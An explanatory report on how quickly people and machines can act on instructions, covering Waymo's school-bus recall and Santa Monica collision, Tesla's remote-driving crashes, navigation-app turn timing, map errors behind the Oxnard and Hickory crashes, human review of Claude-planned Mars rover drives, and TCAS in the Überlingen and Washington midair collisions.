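The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus because a child may step out from in front of it too late for anyone to brake. A car that checks only for people already in its path does not provide that protection, even though Waymo could say that its safeguard worked as designed if the sensors found nobody there.

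A safer design would require much stronger evidence for the car to move than for it to stay put. The car waits unnecessarily if the helper wrongly says that the signals are on, but it may drive into the path of a child if the helper wrongly says they are off. With this design, Waymo's cars would sometimes wait behind a broken-down bus, which would annoy other drivers.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's cars had begun to pass stopped school buses the previous autumn, for a different reason. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software release from August 2025. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way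 and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

On 22 September 2025, Waymo recorded the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. Its engineers found the cause in October, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company announced a formal recall in December, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that it would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

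The car in Austin passed the bus almost two months after Waymo completed the update. The update stopped the software from ranking the need to clear the way above waiting for the bus, but it could not prevent a helper from giving a wrong answer.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, argues that Waymo should have had other options ready while it worked on its problem with school buses. He suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking software to keep the cars away from the buses. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but gives no detailed calculation. Waymo says it did better than people even before the fixes.

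Koopman's point about software versions is stronger. If a new release can introduce a fault, miles driven with older releases don't show that the new one is safe. This applies to the figure Waymo gave Markey, 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. Waymo's recall report supports Koopman's point, since the problem appeared only with the August release.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had documented another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing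 the street.

So the update did not end the violations, but the rate may still have fallen. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards. The total number is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, but Koopman notes that the Atlanta reports depend on witnesses, so cities without cameras probably miss many violations.

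### A child in the road in Santa Monica

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane at drop-off time. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), braked and hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

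No helper took part until after the collision. A helper in Novi then called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Waymo says that collision alerts reach its staff in about a tenth of a second. These alerts are useful for getting help but come too late to prevent the harm.

Even a helper watching live video could have done little. With a delay of 0.15 s each way and the 1.5 s a surprised driver typically needs to react, the car would have travelled almost 14 m before the brakes responded.

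Waymo compared its car with its own computer model of an attentive human driver and concluded that the modeled driver would have hit the girl at a higher speed. The NTSB has not published an impact speed or the distance at which the girl came into view.

Such a comparison depends heavily on the assumed response time. Suppose a child appears 8 m ahead and the driver brakes at 7 m/s². The quick driver in the table responds in 0.63 s, the surprise-based model's figure for evidence that arrives all at once.

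| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responds in 0.63 s | 17 mph | 8 mph |
| Responds in 1.5 s | 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Responds in 1.5 s, but slowed down beforehand | 10 mph | 3 mph |

The drivers in the first two rows are both attentive, but one hits the child at twice the speed of the other. A car that reacts faster than the second driver may still do worse than the third driver, who slowed down before there was anything to react to.

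The more serious objection is therefore that the comparison starts too late. Many careful drivers would slow down for a line of cars outside a school because a child might get out of one. If the modelled driver approaches at the same 17 mph as the Waymo, the comparison covers only reactions and leaves out this caution.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for those surroundings and whether it kept to posted speed limits. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the site was only about 12 m beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 s.

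The agency is also examining what the car did after the impact. Waymo's letter says its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, with or without a helper's confirmation. In Santa Monica the car stopped in its lane and moved to the kerb later. Stopping first seems safer after hitting a pedestrian, who might be lying in front of the car or under it. It also gives a helper time to look at the cameras before the car moves again.

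### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort, for when a car is stuck and other kinds of help have failed. The remote operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes of cars under remote control. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes two in Austin. In July 2025, a remote operator drove over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both times, an employee in the car as a safety monitor had asked for remote help.

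The third crash was in Houston in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the operator was trying to get a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Network delay alone is unlikely to explain these crashes. Tesla has not published its latency, but with Waymo's American figure of 150 ms each way, a car would travel 1.2 m during the round trip at 9 mph and less than 0.3 m at 2 mph. The obstacles were stationary, so the operators could have stopped and looked as long as they liked. A poor view seems a more likely cause, at least in Houston, where a stump in the grass may have been hard to see on camera but might have been noticed by a person standing beside the car.

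Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because crash reports leave out every car that an operator moved safely. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for these interventions. More cases may have followed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst's newsletter, counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports available in late November.

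The low speed limit kept the damage small. It also restricts remote driving to situations where there is usually time to stop and check. If Tesla raised the limit to 15 m/s, the car would travel 4.5 m during the same round-trip delay, and the operator would have to deal with moving traffic.

### Lost connections and too many questions at once

A car that loses its connection can't get an answer from a remote helper. Waymo, Motional and Nuro say their cars would then come to a safe stop. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to stop. If one of Waymo's offices fails, another takes over its work. Tesla's system checks the quality of the connection before it accepts an operator's commands.

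Markey's office sees the cars' need to stop as evidence that they rely on their helpers. The companies say the cars drive safely without remote help. Both can be right, since a car may be able to avoid a crash by itself but still need help to finish its journey.

Stopping works well for one car with a bad connection, but much less well when many cars stop together. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a power cut in San Francisco stalled nearly 1,600 Waymos in December 2025. When traffic lights go dark across a city, cars at many junctions have the same problem within minutes and may all send requests for help.

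Simultaneous requests can quickly overwhelm the staff. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 s. On an ordinary day, an average of 25 helpers are busy, so a staff of 70 is plenty. But if 1,600 cars send requests at the same moment, each of the 70 helpers has about 23 to handle, and the last car waits more than 11 minutes for an answer. It may then reach another dark traffic light and need help again.

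Hiring enough people for such a day would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and, when needed, calls in more of them or reduces the number of taxis available. That can prevent a slow build-up of requests, but it does little for cars already on the road when the power fails. Those cars need software that can handle a junction where the traffic lights are out without remote help. Sending a single instruction to every car in the affected area might also help, though a mistake in it would affect all of them.

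A long wait mostly inconveniences passengers, but stalled taxis can also delay ambulances and fire engines. Walford reports that in July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, gave developers of driverless vehicles until the end of the month to resolve persistent interference with emergency services. He cited repeated cases of vehicles entering active emergency scenes or obstructing emergency vehicles.

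## Route instructions on the road and on Mars

A remote helper who suggests a way round an obstacle is giving the taxi a short route. Navigation apps give human drivers longer ones. Before setting off, a driver can review the whole route and choose another. But when the app announces a turn while the car is moving at 50 km/h, the driver has only seconds to hear the instruction, find the turn and slow down.

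### When to announce a turn

Davis (1989), in *Back Seat Driver*, an MIT thesis about an early navigation system with a synthetic voice, gives a formula for where an announcement must start:

distance before the turn = speed × (speaking time + reaction time)

Davis allowed drivers 2 s to react, and the voice spoke three words a second. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), "Take a left here" takes 1.3 s to say and, including the reaction time, must start 46 m before the turn. A 15-word instruction that includes a landmark and a lane takes 5 s to say and must start 97 m before the turn.

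The formula leaves out the distance the car needs to slow down, so Davis's system gave a separate warning to drivers who were approaching a turn too fast. It assumed that an average driver accepts a sideways acceleration of at most 0.1 g, or about 1 m/s². Sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is the car's speed and r is the radius of the turn, so a driver would take a turn with a 25 m radius at no more than about 5 m/s (18 km/h).

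Modern apps spread each instruction over several prompts. *Navigation Voice Prompt Triggering* (Hardy, 2013) lists the timings for OsmAnd, an open-source app. At its default driving speed of 45 km/h, the app tells the driver to prepare 115 s before a turn, gives the distance at 22 s and announces the turn itself at 6.7 s, or 83 m. The last prompt comes further from the turn at higher speeds, and always at least 12 m away because the phone's estimate of its position may be slightly wrong.

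Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, replayed 48 routes through three popular apps. The table gives the median distance and time at which the first prompt came for the 170 manoeuvres that all three apps announced.

| App | Distance before the manoeuvre | Time before the manoeuvre |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple Maps | 468 m | 41.6 s |
| Waze | 369 m | 33.5 s |
| Google Maps | 259 m | 25.3 s |

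On other drives, a passenger gave directions while Google Maps ran with its sound off. The passenger and the app gave their first instructions at similar times, a median of 22.8 s and 24.7 s before the driver completed the manoeuvre, but their wording differed. The passenger never gave a distance and used words such as "here" or "now" for 44% of the manoeuvres, while the app gave a distance for about a third and almost never used such words. This was only one passenger in one city, but Davis's test drivers had complained that distances were hard to judge.

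Some of the drivers began to turn as soon as they heard "left", so Davis put the landmark first, as in "At the next set of lights, take a left". Drivers waiting at a red light protested when the voice told them to turn "now", and Davis changed the word to "here".

Two recent simulator studies tested how early drivers should get a navigation prompt, using a display that projects arrows onto their view of the road. In *Effects of Multimodal AR-HUD Navigation Prompt Mode and Timing on Driving Behavior*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 30 young drivers prompts 2,000, 1,000 or 500 m before a turn, and 1,000 m worked best. They argue that drivers may forget an earlier prompt, while a much later one leaves too little time to change lanes. In *Influence of Multimodal AR-HUD Navigation Prompt Design on Driving Behavior*, Liu, Yang and Du (2026) used a junction with two parallel roads only 5 m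 apart. Their 26 drivers did best with a prompt at 400 m and worst with one at 1,000 m.

The layout may explain part of the difference, because a driver choosing between two nearly identical turns must remember the instruction exactly. But the effects were small. When the voice and the arrow were presented together, Liu and colleagues' drivers responded in 0.38 s after the 400 m prompt and 0.49 s after the 1,000 m prompt. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.5 m in the extra 0.11 s. The study measured response time with a simulated emergency-braking task, which does not show how many drivers would have taken the wrong road. The simulated road also had no other traffic, so drivers gained little from extra time to change lanes.

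### A turn announced too late at 50 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the app begins its only announcement, "At the lights, turn right onto Station Road", 60 m before the turn. The eight words take 2.7 s at Davis's speaking rate, and the driver needs another 2 s to react. The car must slow to 5 m/s for the turn, which takes 28 m of moderate braking at 3 m/s² or 12 m of hard braking at 7 m/s². The table compares this message with the shorter "Turn right here".

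| Message and braking | Time available | Time required | Time margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight words, moderate braking | 2.3 s | 4.7 s | −2.4 s |
| Eight words, hard braking | 3.5 s | 4.7 s | −1.2 s |
| Three words, moderate braking | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | −0.7 s |
| Three words, hard braking | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | +0.5 s |

With the longer message, the driver cannot make the turn even by braking hard. The shorter message makes the turn just possible, but the car behind could then hit the braking car. If the driver behind takes 1.25 s to respond to the brake lights and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars must be at least 11 m to avoid a collision.

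The longer message would have to start 93 m before the turn to leave room for moderate braking. At 50 km/h, OsmAnd gives its final prompt at almost exactly that distance. If the driver must also cross two lanes and each lane change takes 5 s, the distance rises to about 230 m. The median first prompt from Google Maps comes at 259 m, which would leave the driver 2 s to wait for a gap in traffic.

A driver can't safely ignore an obstacle in the lane, but a missed turn usually adds only a few minutes to the trip, because the driver can carry on while the app finds a new route. A late announcement is therefore dangerous mainly if the driver tries to follow it, so an app should stay silent once it is too late to announce the turn. OsmAnd mutes prompts for turns the car has already passed.

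Speech is also a poor choice in an emergency because it takes long to deliver. Design guidelines from the U.S. Department of Transportation recommend simple tones or recognisable sounds, such as a horn, when the driver must respond immediately, and speech when the driver must prepare for something further ahead.

### The wrong right turn in Oxnard

Before dawn on 24 February 2015, a truck driver in Oxnard, California, was using Google Maps to find his way to a job. He meant to turn right at a junction just beyond a level crossing. Instead he turned 57 feet (17 m) too early, onto the railway, and his truck and trailer got stuck on the tracks about 80 feet from the road. A commuter train hit them 12 minutes later. The train's engineer died of his injuries, and 32 other people on board were hurt.

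According to the NTSB's *Train and Truck Crash on Railroad Right-of-Way and Subsequent Fire*, the probable cause of the crash was the driver's acute fatigue and unfamiliarity with the area. He had been awake for more than 24 hours. The app had no data on level crossings, and the agency concluded that such data would have made his mistake less likely.

Better timing alone would probably not have solved the problem. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers the 17 m between the two right turns in 1.25 s, so any announcement early enough for the second turn also comes before the first. That distance is not much larger than the 12 m that OsmAnd allows for position error. The driver needed different words, such as "After the railway crossing, turn right". Davis had already listed railway crossings as useful landmarks in 1989. Fortune (2015) reported a related suggestion that drivers turn onto tracks because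 they misjudge the distances their navigation systems announce.

The truck driver had far more time to act than the train crew. Signs at the crossing showed the railway's emergency telephone number, and he had 12 minutes to call it. He tried to push the truck off the tracks and told police he had been too panicked to call 911. The student engineer driving the train applied the emergency brakes about 8 s before impact. If the train slowed at 1 m/s², braking reduced its speed by only 18 mph. The truck's lights had been visible from more than half a mile away, but they blended with the headlights of cars on the parallel road.

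Drivers had made similar mistakes before. In 2010 another driver turned right onto the tracks at the same crossing, and a train struck her car at low speed. In 2008 navigation devices guided two drivers onto the tracks in Mount Kisco, New York. The state then extended the road markings across the crossing there and put up plastic posts to discourage the turn. Six months after its 2015 crash, Oxnard made similar changes, which work for every driver regardless of the app they use.

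### What the map makers did

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) keeps a database of about 250,000 American level crossings. In June 2015 Google agreed to add it to its maps, and by the next spring four other companies had agreed to do the same, though several said other projects came first. The FRA also had to check the data for errors. In December 2016 the NTSB asked 14 companies and organisations to include level crossings in their navigation apps.

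Almost three years later, Engadget's *Navigation apps still lack railroad safety info the NTSB requested* (2019) reported that Google, Apple and Microsoft had still not done so. Google had told the NTSB that the extra data might crowd the map and distract drivers, according to The Map Room's *Tech Companies Ignore NTSB Request to Add Railway Crossings to Their Maps*. Garmin and TomTom said they already had crossing data.

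Google's concern is reasonable if the app announces every crossing, since most drivers will cross without difficulty and may learn to ignore the message. The concern is weaker for a crossing just before a turn, where a driver could mistake the tracks for the road. An app could identify those crossings when it calculates the route and announce only those.

Volunteers for OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, had begun updating American crossings in 2017, using site visits, street-level photographs and public data. In a letter to the group's American branch, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2023), accepted this work as meeting the request. But the recommendation remained open for 10 of the 14 recipients in January 2024, according to the NTSB's *Testimony before the Railroads, Pipelines, and Hazardous Materials Subcommittee*. In her spoken testimony, Homendy (2024) praised Waze,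 which Google owns, for alerting drivers to crossings and named Google, Apple and Microsoft among the companies that had yet to act.

Waze alerts drivers to railroad crossings, but its help page, *Manage railroad crossing alerts*, warns that the app may not know about a crossing that no editor or partner has reported. Google Maps has also begun to show crossings during navigation, with a banner that reads "Expect Delays", according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps starts showing railroad crossing alerts during navigation*. A driver who sees the banner learns that a crossing is near, but not that the next opening on the right is a railway line.

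### A missing bridge in North Carolina

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drove off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, and drowned in the creek below. Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press that his family's lawsuit claims he was following Google Maps and that Google knew about the collapse. In September 2020, another resident had used the map's "suggest an edit" feature to report that it was directing drivers over the bridge. Google emailed her that November to confirm that it had received her report and was reviewing it. The family alleges that the company did nothing more. Google expressed sympathy and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

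If the family's account is right, the driver had a few seconds to notice a mistake that Google had had two years to correct. At 50 km/h, a driver who responds in 1.5 s and brakes hard on a dry road needs 35 m to stop. Headlights reach well beyond that, but a gap in the road is much harder to see at night than a stopped car. Earlier or clearer directions would only have made him more confident in a route that led to the bridge.

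The lawsuit also describes the bridge as unmarked and without barricades, according to *Google Maps Lawsuit Alleges Inaccurate Map Killed Philip Paxson*. A barrier would have protected drivers with an old map or none at all. Even with a barrier, there would have been no excuse for leaving the bridge on the route, because barriers can fall over or disappear.

### Planning a drive on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes planned by Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had time to check each route before the rover moved, but they could not have steered it from Earth.

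Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the distance between Earth and Mars as 362 million km, which a radio signal crosses in about 20 minutes. An engineer who saw a rock in the rover's path would be looking at a 20-minute-old picture, and a command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. Perseverance covered 246 m in two and a half hours on its second drive, an average of less than 0.03 m/s. Even at that speed, it would travel about 66 m in those 40 minutes.

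Engineers send the rover a whole route in advance because stopping every 10 m to wait for instructions, though safe, would add about 16 hours to a 246 m drive in signal delay alone. The route is a series of waypoints where the rover starts following new instructions. Human planners usually place them no more than 100 m apart.

For these drives, Claude analysed images taken from Mars orbit and data on the slope of the ground. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), it identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, reviewed and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

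The engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables to predict its position and find hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves and divided it more finely in one narrow corridor, because ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did. An earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out.

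The simulation and the ground-level pictures guarded against different mistakes. A virtual rover can show that a command would tip the real one over on a known slope, but it can't reveal a hazard missing from its terrain model.

Perseverance drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December. Between waypoints, its onboard navigation system, AutoNav, had to steer round obstacles without help from Earth. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation made from the rover's data, shows the alternative paths the rover evaluated on the second drive. AutoNav works from the rover's viewpoint and cannot plan far ahead, so it still needs a good route to follow.

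Anthropic reports that the engineers made only minor changes and expect the method to halve their planning time. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would make a serious mistake, or how often the engineers would catch it. But the engineers' review did change the route before the rover moved.

### Finding time to check a route

The engineers received the rover's route while the rover was standing still. A car's route also exists before the car moves, but a driver who reviews it sees only a line on a screen, which doesn't show whether a bridge has collapsed. The map maker can check this more easily, and one correction protects everyone who uses the map. Announcing the turns earlier doesn't replace that check, because it gives the driver more time to prepare but no new information about whether the road is still there.

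Stopping during a journey can provide more time to respond. Perseverance can wait almost anywhere on firm, level ground. A driver who doubts an instruction can go past the turn, park in a side street and look at the map. On a motorway, the next safe place to stop may be several kilometres away, so the driver should be able to keep going without deciding at once. In Oxnard, stopping was dangerous once the truck was on the tracks.

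A road may flood an hour into the journey, so the app has to check for closures before departure and keep checking along the way. Even a late alert can be useful. At 50 km/h, a driver who is alerted 400 m from the water has almost 29 s before reaching it and needs only 35 m to stop.

New reports are also harder to trust, because a single message about a closed bridge may be a mistake or a prank. The app could route drivers around the bridge while someone checks, since this may save a life and usually means only a detour if the report is false. But if the bridge is the only quick way to a hospital, a false closure could also do serious harm, and someone would need to check the report within hours.

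## Pilots given seconds: collision instructions and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airline pilots cannot delay when a collision-avoidance system tells them to climb because another aircraft is half a minute away, or when software starts pushing their aircraft's nose down. Designers of both systems expected pilots to respond within about five seconds. Collision instructions have worked well when crews followed them. The software that pushed the nose down on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

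### How TCAS arrives at one order

Large airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic control. American regulators began to require it in 1989, after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, bearing and height. It then estimates the time until closest approach, a measure much like time to collision on the road.

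If another aircraft comes too close, the crew first hears "Traffic, traffic" and sees that aircraft's symbol change on a display. Pilots use this traffic advisory to look for the other aircraft, but they may not manoeuvre on it alone. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb". Despite its name, this is an order, and airlines train crews to follow it even if a controller has told them otherwise.

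Slides from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, show how TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent. It gives no order if the two aircraft will pass far enough apart sideways. Otherwise, it requires a vertical gap of 300 to 700 ft at the closest approach. If only a descent would achieve that gap, it orders one. If either direction would, it picks the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

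Simulations of TCAS usually assume that pilots start to comply five seconds after the first order and three seconds after a later one. Suppose an order to climb comes 30 s before the closest approach, and the aircraft takes 3 s to reach a climb rate of 1,500 ft per minute. A pilot who starts after 5 s gains about 590 ft, while one who starts after 15 s gains about 340 ft, which is close to the minimum. If the other crew descends at the same rate, the gap doubles.

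Real pilots often respond more weakly than this. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports radar monitoring in which only 13% of responses to climb orders were as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed. In 63% of cases the pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in 24% they moved the opposite way. Some of the pilots who moved the opposite way had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they did not need to climb. That makes the 24% figure less alarming, although a pilot who makes this decision may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

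Pilots have some reason to doubt the orders. An aircraft climbing fast towards a level 1,000 ft below another can trigger an order even if it is about to level off safely. TCAS also makes no allowance for the smaller distances that are normal when pilots keep apart by sight. The FAA, in guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, acknowledges such conflicts with air traffic procedures but warns that a late or reluctant response can cancel the protection. A crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

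### Two contradictory orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both had been flying at 36,000 ft towards the same point, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

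| Time before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 s | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 s | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS orders a descent | TCAS orders a climb as the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 34 s | Pilot starts to descend | |
| 33 s | | Another pilot points out the order to climb |
| 29 s | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
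| 22 s | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 13 s | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich | |
| 8 s | | TCAS orders a faster climb |

The Tupolev crew had enough time to respond to the TCAS order to climb, which came 36 s before the collision. Within 3 s, a pilot behind the commander said that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in the right-hand seat answered that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the TCAS order, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his instruction, the instructor acknowledged it, and the pilot pushed the nose down again.

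Even staying level would have kept the Tupolev clear of the Boeing. Descending at the 1,500 ft per minute it first reached, the Boeing would have been about 700 ft lower by the time their paths crossed. The Tupolev's crew responded quickly, but to the wrong instruction. A longer warning might have given them time to resolve the contradiction, but it would also have given the controller more time to repeat the wrong instruction.

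The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but his instruction would still have separated them if the Boeing had stayed level. But TCAS coordinates its orders between aircraft, and he did not know about those orders. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing crew told Zurich that they were descending. The controller also told the Tupolev crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was on their left.

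The BFU concluded that crews must have only one permitted response to a TCAS instruction. If each crew can choose whom to obey, one may follow the controller and the other TCAS, and both may then climb or both descend. There is a reasonable case for trusting the controller instead, who can see other traffic and may know of a plan that TCAS cannot predict. In the passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the BFU calls TCAS a "last line of defence" and accepts that following it may mean breaking a controller's instruction. Checking with the controller first, the BFU argued, could leave too little time to avoid the other aircraft.

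The BFU found that before the accident, the international rules, national rules and manufacturers' instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company, which for years had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while the other rested. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, says TCAS orders take precedence over everything except basics such as avoiding the ground.

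The Boeing crew followed their TCAS instruction but still died, because the coordination works only if both crews comply. TCAS could already reverse an instruction in some circumstances, but over Überlingen it instructed each crew to climb or descend faster in the original direction. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a research centre at MIT, describes a change proposed in 2004 after European experts found weaknesses in the reversal software when one crew ignores its instruction. Version 7.1 of TCAS improved reversals when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", according to an FAA booklet, because the old wording did not make clear that the pilot had to climb or descend more slowly.

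### No order below 900 feet: Washington, 2025

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Washington's Reagan airport when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter at 278 ft. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" from its TCAS 19.2 s before the collision, but the system gave no instruction to climb.

TCAS blocks climb and descend orders when a descending aircraft is less than 900 ft above the ground. The jet was at 448 ft when the advisory sounded. The designers set the 900 ft limit because aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger orders in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes such false alarms easier to prevent, but regulators never changed the limit.

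The jet's crew therefore had to find the helicopter and avoid it by sight. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 s for a pilot to recognise an approaching aircraft, see that it is on a collision course, decide what to do and act, and for the aircraft to respond. Measured from the advisory, the time margin was +6.7 s. But the lights of Washington hid the helicopter until about 10 s before the collision, and measured from then, the margin was −2.5 s.

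Even the 10 s applies only if someone was looking in the right place. The captain was making the final turn towards the runway at night, while the first officer was monitoring the approach and another aircraft that was taking off. The "Traffic, traffic" alert did not indicate where to look, so one of them would first have had to check a display. An aircraft on a collision course also barely moves across the windscreen, which makes it hard to notice. The crew saw the helicopter and pulled up sharply about one second before impact.

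Several other warnings were possible, and the table shows why none of them worked.

| Time before collision | Warning | What prevented it from helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 s | Spoken alert in the jet, based on other aircraft's broadcast or relayed positions | The jet did not have the equipment |
| 48 s | Alert from an app on the helicopter crew's tablets | Their helmets could not play the sound, and crews rarely looked at the tablets when flying low |
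| 26 s | Conflict alert in the control tower | The controller first asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet |
| 19 s | TCAS advisory in the jet | It gave no order and the helicopter was hard to see |
| 17 s | Controller's instruction to pass behind the jet | The helicopter crew did not hear the key words |

The last instruction failed because one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 s while the controller was speaking, and a crew cannot listen and transmit at the same time on that radio channel. The helicopter's cockpit recorder picked up the sentence without the words "pass behind". Two seconds later the instructor pilot replied that he had the aircraft in sight, probably while looking at a different one.

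That mistake may have begun almost two minutes earlier. When the controller first described the jet, he said it was circling to runway 33, but the helicopter crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor reception. Five aircraft were approaching from the south, most of them towards runway 1, and each looked like a point of light through night-vision goggles. The instructor immediately reported the jet in sight, when it was about 12 km away. The controller could reasonably assume from this answer that the crew was watching the right aircraft.

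If the helicopter crew had heard the instruction to pass behind, they would have had at most 4.5 s to respond, minus the time the controller took to finish speaking. They would also have had to realise that they were watching the wrong aircraft. A direct order to turn or stop would have required less from them. The jet's crew could hear the controller approve "visual separation", which meant that the helicopter crew had taken responsibility for avoiding them. If the jet's crew were listening, they may have worried less about the TCAS advisory.

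Poor information about height made matters worse. The helicopter's route had a ceiling of 200 ft, and the NTSB thinks the crew believed they were below it because their pressure altimeter probably read about 100 ft too low. Air pushed down by the rotor raises the pressure at the sensor, which makes the altimeter show a lower height, and external fuel-tank supports increased the error. In tests of similar helicopters, permitted instrument errors, airflow and temperature together accounted for the error, so the altimeter could be this far out and still meet its specifications.

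A 100 ft altitude error hardly matters for aircraft kept 1,000 ft apart. On this route, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the 200 ft ceiling on the stretch where the crash happened. Flying at the ceiling would have put the helicopter only 78 ft lower than it was, so a correct altimeter might have turned the collision into a near miss, but it would not have made the route safe. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) places much of the blame on airspace design and oversight. The FAA had put the helicopter route close to the approach to runway 33 and relied on pilots to see each other. It removed that section of the route in March 2025.

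### Whether TCAS should give orders closer to the ground

After the crash, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with lower limits for TCAS orders. The researchers ran each version at least 100 times with different measurement errors and assumed that pilots would comply after five seconds. They counted a near miss whenever the two aircraft passed within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

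Letting the existing TCAS give orders down to 300 ft reduced the risk of a near miss by more than 65%. With ACAS Xa, the next generation of the system, the same change reduced it by more than 90%. ACAS Xa also uses the positions aircraft broadcast, and it estimates the probability of a collision instead of applying fixed rules. Without a lower limit, it would have given the jet's crew an advisory about 8 s earlier, but still no order.

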